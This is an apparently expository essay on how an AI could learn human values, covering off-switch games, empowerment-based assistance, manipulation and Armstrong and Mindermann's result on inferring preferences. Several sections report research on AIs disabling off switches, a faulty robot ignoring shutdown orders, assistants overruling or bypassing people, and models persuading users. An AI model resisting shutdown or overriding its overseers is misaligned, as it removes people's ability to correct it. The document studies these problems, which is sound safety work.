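Around 2010, readers on LessWrong were asking how anyone would check an AI's research on human values. One of them, who had told the advocate of emulation that either route required neuroscience, wrote that in Yudkowsky's plan "the AI is the neuroscientist". The AI would work out how people make decisions, extrapolate what they want and carry it out, while some interim form of friendliness stopped it from killing anyone or creating conscious simulated people. People would have to trust the AI's methods to feel secure that it was discovering human morality and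 not some similar but crucially different feature of human thinking, so the plan would depend on human judgement in any case. The reader added that humans could in principle do all the same research, though much more slowly, and suggested that anyone uneasy about leaving it to the AI think through how people would do it alone.

The suggestion to do the research without AI is a good exercise, though following it would give up the main attraction of delegation. If nobody can describe what a team of human scientists would do at some step, as with Yudkowsky's "something complicated," then nobody has specified that step for the AI either.

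Another reader, who had worked in software testing, imagined an AI scanning their brain and reporting a hidden desire to murder their father and sleep with their mother. The reader would deny it, and asked whether this would show that the AI knew them better than they knew themselves or that it had a bug. They thought people would need to see scans outperform introspection for decades before trusting them, and preferred an AI that learned by asking questions and running experiments with volunteers.

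The reply was that correctness has to rest on theory. Designers should have strong theoretical grounds for believing that the AI's method works, and should test the theory's assumptions wherever they can, without expecting to test every conclusion. The tester took this to mean that designers would put no neuroscience into the AI. They would build a provably good scientist, let it design its own scanner and experiments, and spot-check the results. The tester conceded that this was "actually a pretty good argument". People trust calculators in this way, on sums that nobody has done by hand. The other reader admitted they had no idea what kind of system could serve as the provably good scientist.

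But proving that the AI is a good scientist would not settle the tester's example. The AI might be right that the desire exists in the tester's brain, and the tester might be right that they don't want to act on it. By Yudkowsky's standard, a repressed wish that someone rejects on reflection is not part of their volition. Even if the neuroscience were perfect, the mistake would then be in the rule that counted the wish as something the person "really wants".

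A critic raised a similar objection to the contributor who wanted to hand over the study of alien values to the AI. Experiments can show that a theory of physics is wrong, but if a procedure extracts the wrong values from someone, there may be no observable sign of the error. The critic concluded that designers who relied on such a procedure would have to get cognitive science right on the first attempt. Predictions of what people will do or say don't have this problem, because anyone can check them against what happens. This partly supports Christiano's black box, but nobody can check a prediction of what a person would say after a thousand years with an infinite computer.

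Another LessWrong contributor suggested testing the AI on volunteers. It would predict their decisions in serious moral situations and keep the predictions sealed until they had decided. Designers could trust the method more if the predictions matched, or if the volunteers endorsed the predicted decisions that differed from their own. A sceptic asked what would count as passing. Some volunteers would be delighted by a future based on their extrapolated values, and some would shrug and defer to the computer. Others would be appalled that it lacked something they held sacred. If the AI knows what they want better than they do, their horror isn't evidence that it made a mistake, so there is little point in asking them.

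The contributor answered that many good ideas, such as marrying for love, are hard to think of but easy to recognise. Designers could also repeat the extraction on new groups of people to see whether the answers agreed. This would catch a faulty scanner but not a faulty rule, because the program that decodes a potted plant might also give the same answer every time.

### How much designers would still have to know

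If the AI learns about human minds itself, its designers no longer need to know facts such as how many drives people have or how habit and planning interact. They still need a rule for deciding which of those facts count as values. The AI can't simply look this rule up, because it needs the rule to interpret whatever it finds.

The remaining task is smaller, since Dewey's formula fits on one line and the facts about human minds that it would let the AI use would not fit in a library. But a mistake in the rule does more damage than a mistake about a fact. An AI that keeps learning will find out if the designers were wrong about how people's memories work. But if they were wrong about what makes a utility function the right one, the AI will interpret all its later evidence, including people's complaints, in light of that mistake. Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the AI use the rule to revise the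 rule, which helps if the first version is good enough for the AI to identify a better one.

How much psychology the rule requires depends on the design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' design needs a model of how people act on their preferences, and even the crudest such model contains a fair amount of psychology. Christiano's design needs almost none, but it relies on a prediction about someone in circumstances that no human has ever been in. It seems designers must either supply more theory of the mind or rely on predictions that are further from anything they can observe.

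People would also need a theory of the AI itself, if its correctness is to rest on theory. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from Yudkowsky's institute, gives more space to designing reliable agents than to specifying values. Its topics include how an agent should make decisions and handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. Christiano has suggested that people might delegate some of this work too. In *Indirect decision theory*, he considers leaving decision theory to the AI and isn't convinced that this would fail.

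Designers could make the rule easier to check by limiting how far the AI extrapolates. If the AI tells Fred that the diamond is in box B, he can open the box and see for himself. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation. He thinks people helping their friends should go no further, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He did not want to limit an AI in this way. One of his reasons for extrapolating at all was that people today might be doing something their descendants will view as we now view slavery, and an AI that told people only what they would readily accept might never mention it.

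## The case for protecting people's choices without a detailed model of their minds

An AI that tells Fred which box the diamond is in and leaves him to open it doesn't need to know why he wants a diamond. Some proposals for safe AI rely mainly on this kind of help. They aim to protect what people value by keeping them able to pursue it, whatever it is. Nobody has to decide whether the pantry's owner really values the Doritos or the old clothes, as long as the owner can still choose and overrule the pantry.

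Researchers have worked out two ways for an AI to protect people's choices without a detailed model of their minds. It can defer to people, letting them correct or stop it, or it can try to increase their empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens next. Both methods seem to require much less knowledge of psychology than learning what people value. Another argument for this approach is that detailed knowledge of human minds is dangerous for an AI to have.

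### Why an uncertain AI would let people stop it

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal if it's switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

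Suppose the smart pantry is considering throwing out the Doritos and ordering fruit. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would be glad (worth 10) and a 40% chance that they would be upset (worth −10). Its options have these expected scores:

- Acting at once scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off scores 0.
- Proposing the change and waiting scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the owner always decides correctly.

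Waiting is better by 4 points because the owner's decision gives the pantry information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain which it is.

But people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting scores 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the pantry's own chance of being wrong. Because the possible gain and loss are equal here, the pantry defers only if it thinks the owner is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it were 95% sure that the owner wanted fruit, it would overrule an owner who erred more than 5% of the time. Overruling people is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give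 the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Deference therefore depends on at least one fact about human minds, which is how often people choose wrongly. This may be hard to find out, because counting a person's mistakes requires some idea of what the person wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed noisy rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics, so it doesn't need a full model of the person, but it still has to obtain those statistics.

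Although a robot that is too confident is hard to correct, designers also can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. A robot that isn't confident enough is of little use, and it becomes less useful the more actions it has to choose between.

### When the AI is wrong about the person, or about itself

Suppose the owner is wrong only 10% of the time, but the pantry estimates 50%. It expects to score 1 by waiting and 2 by acting, so it throws out the Doritos, when waiting would have scored 5. If it instead trusts an owner who is wrong half the time, it scores 1 rather than 2. In this example, too little trust loses more points than too much, although other numbers could reverse that.

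Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) offer a partial defence in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders and may disobey. If the person sometimes errs, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

A robot that makes the best possible use of its information will behave differently if it misjudges how often the person errs. The same mistake won't change the behavior of a simpler robot that starts with no expectations about what people want and adopts whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely. If this robot overestimates the person's errors, it scales up its estimates of all their preferences equally, so it still ranks the options the same way. This result assumes random errors, and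 Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's real errors aren't random.

They also found that a robot with no concept of something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Extra, irrelevant concepts make it more obedient. They suggest giving the robot more concepts than it probably needs and having it obey every order during a trial period. If many orders make no sense under any preferences it can represent, the robot is probably missing a concept and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

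Obedience can also fail when the AI is right about the person's reliability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose reward function may contain a programming error. In one game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on their preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. If it does, the robot rates the risky action best whatever the person prefers, and takes it even if ordered to shut down. The person loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points overall, which is more than they can gain from the other cases.

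This is a serious objection, because people most need an off switch when something else in the design has gone wrong. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. In the same game, a robot with hard-coded shutdown needs no understanding of psychology and lets the person score 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can, and offering it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong.

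The AI may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI helping someone delete files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code was written for. These are the payoffs for running the code:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
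|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person should say yes only if they have the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the new system and runs the other code without asking, the average payoff is 1.75. So the AI does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal. The AI could always defer if the person knew everything it knew, but giving the person only some of the missing information can make it defer less.

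In this game, the person benefits from the AI's independence. But a powerful AI would know more than people about almost everything, so it would often have a reason to bypass them. They would struggle to check that it was doing so for their benefit. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

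One response is to ask for deference only in some situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the aim relative to specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different ones. This deals with the case of the toddler, but somebody still has to specify the circumstances. The AI needs almost no psychology if it must obey any authorised adult, but a lot if it must obey anyone who is thinking clearly.

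### Giving people more influence over what happens

Deference lets people stop an AI from doing harm, but it doesn't tell the AI how to help. Empowerment is meant to do that. It measures how much information a person's action carries about what happens afterwards:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = the average of log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the person's action and *s⁺* is a later situation. The top of the fraction is the probability of that later situation given the action, and the bottom is its probability when the action is unknown.

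Suppose someone is equally likely to go through any of four doors, each of which leads to a different room. Knowing which door they chose raises the chance of correctly guessing their room from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If the doors lead to two rooms, with two doors for each, the person has 1 bit. If all the doors lead to the same room, the person has 0 bits because the choice makes no difference to where they end up.

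The argument for maximising empowerment is that people with more control can pursue almost any goal better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a version of this, in which greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants certain outcomes, such as a fire in their kitchen.

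The accompanying experiments trained an assistant to estimate what would probably happen with and without knowledge of the person's latest action, and rewarded it for increasing the difference. In one test, a simulated person crossed a grid while the assistant moved obstacles. An earlier empowerment method worked about as well with two obstacles, but did worse than random actions on the harder versions, where the new method did much better. In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around for a simulated cook, with these scores:

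| Kitchen | Maximising empowerment | Inferring rewards | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead without representing what the cook wanted. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used programs in place of people.

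Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related method on human programmers. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was, then trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the one trained this way. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, against 6.2%). The method didn't require information about what program anyone wanted to write, but it relied on a language model that could already predict well what people write.

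Ellis and colleagues suggest that later assistants could predict when a person would take an action and take it for them. The smart pantry already does this, since its owner's most predictable action is eating any Doritos within reach. Coding is an unusually safe way to test the idea because programmers rarely regret typing the obvious next line.

The pantry's owner also deliberately limited their own options by keeping few Doritos in the house. An assistant that maximised those options would fill the pantry. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday once they have a child, and says an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child. In both cases, the assistant has to know which options people are happy to lose.

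Another weakness of the version of empowerment in these experiments is that it depends on what people actually do, so someone who always goes to their favourite room scores 0 bits, even with all four doors open to different rooms. An AI could increase their score by making them indecisive. The original definition of empowerment avoids this by using whichever pattern of choices would give the person the most influence, but it is hard to calculate in complex settings.

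### Empowering one person can disempower another

A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving everyone else with fewer places to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids that contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

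Each of four kinds of assistant was tested in 100 random layouts. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered a bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them wouldn't help the user.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it were even less safe for bystanders than those that maximised empowerment, with rates from 49% to 96%. The highest rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. Assistants that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move around, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

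An assistant could instead try to empower everyone. When Yang and colleagues trained one to increase the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained influence in 52% of the layouts where they had previously lost it, and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers also chose to weight the two people equally, and the measure provides no way to decide how much one person's influence should count against another's. Societies usually settle such questions by asking what people need the influence for. A patient's control over their own treatment matters more than a visitor's control over the thermostat, but an AI can't tell this from the amount of influence each person has.

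### Whether knowing minds is itself dangerous

An AI that understands people well can use that understanding to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled this with a system that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day, aiming to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences and five exploit their irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The more closely a video matches the user on both sets of features, the more likely they are to finish it. However, the user benefits only from a match with their preferences, and loses if the video is worse than what they would otherwise have done with the time.

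A recommender that knew both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish only 46%, but the average benefit was about +3. Recommenders that initially knew only the preferences or only the irrationalities were equally good at getting people to watch, but the one that knew the irrationalities did more harm at first because it knew nothing else about users. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values.

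That ranking follows almost directly from the model's design, in which satisfying preferences is the only thing that benefits users. The other results are more informative. As the recommenders learned from what people watched, they all moved towards behaving like the one that knew everything, so withholding knowledge only delayed the harm. The system that helped users was also very well informed, but it had a different aim. The model therefore supports keeping psychological knowledge from an AI with bad or unfinished aims, but not from one that already has good aims.

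Evidence on persuasion suggests that knowledge of the particular person may not matter most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people that tailoring arguments to the individual helped only a little. Training models to be persuasive helped much more, and also made their claims less accurate. Personal details mattered more in a smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or a language model. The model did about as well as humans when it had no personal details about its opponent, but with basic details it had 81% higher odds than a human of increasing the opponent's agreement. If the larger study's results are typical, an AI could manipulate people effectively without knowing much about any one of them.

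Another worry is that a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. Bostrom's 2014 book calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Suppose an AI wants to know how someone would react to terrible news and runs a thousand precise simulations of them hearing it. If the simulations have feelings, the AI has caused the distress a thousand times, and it may then delete the simulations. Unlike Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's example, whom somebody wanted to create, these simulated people would exist only as a by-product of a prediction.

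This is a good reason to prefer deference where it works, since asking the real person doesn't create another mind. It is a weaker objection to modelling minds in general, because an AI can make many good predictions without simulating anyone in detail. The pantry's records of what its owner eats, for example, are surely not conscious. But nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be before it has feelings, so a cautious designer would keep simulations well below that level. The worry applies more to Christiano's proposal if the AI ever runs its model of a person thinking for a very long time, instead of only reasoning about what the model would conclude.

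### Telling help from manipulation

Suppose the pantry knows that its owner feels guilty about their weight. It asks, "Shall I get rid of the food that's making you miserable?" and the owner says yes. The pantry deferred by waiting for permission, and the owner had as much influence over the outcome as before, because a no would have kept the Doritos. Neither mechanism detects a problem, even though the pantry used the owner's guilt to make the decision for them.

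The defenders have a good first reply, which is that the robot in the off-switch game, like a well-designed value learner, has no reason to ask a leading question. Manipulation is mainly a danger from an AI whose goal is something other than the person's good, or that has an error like the one in Carey's game. But this is also the kind of AI that people most need to be able to stop.

Even a well-meaning AI has to choose how to word its questions. People are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and there may be no neutral version. To choose between them without steering the patient, the AI needs some idea of how the patient would decide if the wording had no effect. That requires a theory of which influences on a choice are part of the patient's own reasoning and which interfere with it.

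Designers could instead give the AI fixed rules, much as consumer law gives buyers time to cancel some purchases without examining each buyer's mind. They might require it to state both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it, or to let people reverse a decision the next day. Such rules would prevent a lot of manipulation without a model of the individual. But psychologists had to discover that the wording of a risk affects people's choices before anyone could write a rule about it, and a powerful AI might find ways of influencing people that nobody has discovered yet.

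## Whether people's values can be inferred without a theory of their mistakes

An AI that infers people's values from what they do also has to tell their reasons from their mistakes, as a simple example shows.

A woman sets an alarm early enough to exercise before work, and presses snooze on 80% of mornings. An AI has watched her for so long that it knows this figure exactly. It assumes noisy rationality, so the chance that she picks an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β is her sensitivity to differences in value. If β is ln 4 (about 1.39), each extra unit of value makes an option four times as likely. At least three explanations fit her behaviour:

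- She prefers sleep. Sleep is worth 6 to her and exercise 5. The difference is 1, so she is four times as likely to snooze, and 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.
- She is impatient. Exercise is worth 10 and sleep 6, but exercise pays off later in the day, and she halves any benefit she has to wait for. When the alarm rings, exercise counts for 5 against 6, so she again snoozes on 80% of mornings.
- She is perverse. Exercise is worth 6 and sleep 5, but her sensitivity is −ln 4, so she is four times as likely to choose the worse option. This also gives 80%.

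If she prefers sleep, a helpful AI would cancel the alarm. If she is impatient, it would help her get up, perhaps by arranging for a friend to wait for her at the gym. If she is perverse, it would also get her up, but it would have reason to do the opposite of nearly everything else she chose, and to treat an order to stop as a sign that continuing was better for her.

A wrong guess can be worse than no help. If she is impatient, her mornings are now worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 on average. Getting her up every day would raise the average to 10, and cancelling the alarm would lower it to 6. If she prefers sleep, the average is now 5.8, and getting her up every day would lower it to 5.

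The alarm seems to be a clue to what she values. Suppose she divides a benefit that is *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. On the evening before, sleep is one step away and counts for 6/2 = 3, while exercise is two steps away and counts for 10/3, or about 3.3. So impatience explains both why she sets the alarm and why she ignores it. But someone could defend the first explanation by adding that she sets the alarm to please her doctor, or that she enjoys waking up and going back to sleep. These additions seem contrived, but an AI needs some grounds for rejecting them.

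### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone never provides grounds for choosing one reward function over another. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy is enough to prove this. For example, a planner that makes someone snooze on 80% of mornings, whatever she wants, is compatible with her wanting sleep, exercise or a career as an astronaut. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced only from what is.

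The AI can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer the simplest. The main result in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and argue as follows:

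1. Running any planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the person values nothing and the planner produces the policy anyway. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
3. These useless pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
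4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple.

The perverse explanation of the snoozing reverses both parts of the sleep explanation. An AI can't choose between the two by preferring the simpler one, although it would act in opposite ways depending on which it believed.

These results assume a programming language in which instructions such as "ignore the input" and "add a minus sign" are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, which would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

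They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the useless ones. They offer three kinds of evidence. First, a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a sensible pair has to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Third, thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

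The conjecture could fail, because the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might calculate what she wants and then distort it. The useless pair would then contain the sensible one, with all of it labelled "planner". A search for the simplest program would find the right mechanism without showing which part of it represents her values. But the reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify her values.

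### Why better prediction doesn't help

In 2015 Christiano had posed a similar challenge, the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. It only has to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

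Predicting the woman's behaviour more accurately doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that copied her perfectly would copy her snoozing too. To do better than she does, the AI must know which parts of her behaviour to discard, which requires a model of her mistakes. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He expected describing human errors to be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question was not well defined.

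He also pointed out that simple error models work well in narrow tasks. Someone driving from one place to another is roughly rational, and their small swerves are roughly random. He doubted that the same methods would work for designing a city or running a company. They work for driving partly because people agree on what a good drive is, so a researcher can recognise a driving error without a general theory of error.

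### Whether looking inside the brain would help

Behaviour is not the only possible evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her decision.

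If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and the quantities in a brain have no labels at all.

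In a 2020 post, Armstrong distinguished two kinds of access to a mind. An observer with black-box access sees only the mind's inputs and outputs. An observer with white-box access also sees its inner workings, but still needs assumptions about which parts are beliefs, which are desires and which are errors.

Brain data would still narrow the choice. The perverse explanation requires machinery that identifies the better option and then avoids it, and neuroscientists would probably notice if the woman's brain had no such machinery. They might find a signal that represents exercise as 10 and a process that halves it. But they could not tell from this whether the halving is a mistake. She might think that she should not sacrifice this morning's comfort for this afternoon's energy, in which case the halving is part of what she values. Separating the brain's planning and habit systems would not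 settle the question either.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People solve problems like this every day. Most people who heard about the woman would guess that she wants to exercise and finds it hard to get up. If they rely on shared normative assumptions to do this, designers could try to give an AI the same assumptions.

The evidence that cultures and individuals judge rationality differently limits this reply but doesn't defeat it. People may disagree about puzzles involving gambles and still agree that nobody's aim in life is to do whatever they happen to do. An AI could also learn from what people say about mistakes, including their own. If the woman says every evening that she wishes she had got up, that should count as some evidence that staying in bed was a mistake. Her words are also behaviour, though, so the AI has to assume that such statements are usually sincere and correct.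 That one assumption could replace many about particular biases, although the choice blindness experiments show that it would sometimes fail.

Another reply appeals to the limits of the brain. Some cognitive scientists explain apparently irrational behaviour as a good use of limited time and thinking power. For example, someone who presses snooze without thinking saves the effort of making a decision while half asleep. If human errors mostly follow from such limits, an AI can work out which planners are plausible. A perverse planner would be implausible, because a mind gains nothing by working hard to find the better option and then rejecting it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Their second point is strongest against theories in which a habit counts as efficient because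 it helped our ancestors reproduce. It is weaker where researchers know the person's goal, as they usually do in a game of chess.

It also helps that human values mostly concern outcomes and stay fairly stable from day to day, which rules out the theory that the woman values snoozing on exactly those mornings when she snoozes. Watching her in more situations would help too, if the AI already knows how she turns wants into choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function can carry over to new environments if the AI has observed behaviour in sufficiently varied ones, even when it can't identify the function completely. But a reversed reward function has the same structure as the original, so to exclude it the AI must also assume that people are generally better than chance at getting what they want.

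That is a safe assumption about people overall, and together these assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. They aren't enough to choose between sleep and impatience, since both are sensible explanations. To do that, an AI must know specifically how people discount the future and judge whether the discounting is an error.

As in the off-switch game, a correct error model can also give an AI a reason to overrule people. If the woman is impatient, dragging her out of bed scores 10 and leaving her in charge scores 6.8. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination. The scores would change if the reward function gave weight to her deciding for herself, but an AI would have to infer that value as well.

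### Inferring preferences with a model of temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences using a model of human behaviour that includes some specific errors. Their program is given the route someone walks through a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. It uses the laws of probability to work out which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise best explain the route. Impatience follows the rule from the alarm example, so the walker divides a delayed benefit by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the impatience.

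Impatient walkers can be naive or sophisticated. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. Both routes are informative. Someone who wanted donuts all along would probably have gone to a closer donut shop than the one the naive walker entered, and someone who is never tempted would have little reason to take the long detour. If the snoozing woman put her alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, that would similarly suggest she expected to be tempted to snooze.

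Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges, because nobody can look up the true preferences of an imaginary walker. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the closer donut shop was open. The program and the judges agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route.

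In the last experiment, 50 people judged a walker's preference from three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. A program that ignores impatience infers that the walker prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the judges chose the café too. This shows that many people don't simply count choices. But the margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided.

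Using human judges as the standard is a normative assumption. It is reasonable for choices about donuts, which people understand well, but an AI most needs help where human judges are unreliable. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for further work.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

Giving an AI the wrong theory of people's mistakes can be worse than giving it none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. An AI that attributes every lapse to impatience might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

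Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the errors from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were perfectly rational, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network played the part of the planner, and the AI had 8,000 demonstrations to learn from. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward the AI would collect if it pursued the reward functions it had inferred:

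| How the AI modelled the demonstrators | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started with a rational planner, then adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical example of the result Armstrong and Mindermann proved. An AI that learned everything from scratch correctly predicted 62–73% of the demonstrators' actions in new mazes, compared with 54–64% for the other methods in the table. Although this method predicted people best, it was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. As Shah explained in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, an AI pursuing a random reward function in these mazes would also score about zero.

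Learning the demonstrators' errors worked well once the AI had either some known rewards or a rational starting point. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because a neural network is an imperfect planner. When the demonstrators were perfectly rational, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only about 87%. The researchers concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results look more favourable to learning. The exact calculation scored 87–99% for the six demonstrators without noise, but below 10% for two of the noisy ones. Its average was 71.9%, lower than that of either successful learning method.

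The best method needs tasks in which researchers already know what people want. Filan mentioned that economists create such tasks by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one, whereas a second thousand dollars may be worth less than the first. But people who plan carefully for lottery tickets in a laboratory may still plan badly in other settings, such as at home at six in the morning. Shah and colleagues assumed that each demonstrator made the same errors in every maze, but they acknowledge that real people probably have different biases for different tasks.

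By the time of the interview, Shah had more sympathy for noisy rationality, which assumes little more than that a person might take any action and is more likely to take better ones. But Shah still expected that inferences based on it would treat repeated errors as preferences.

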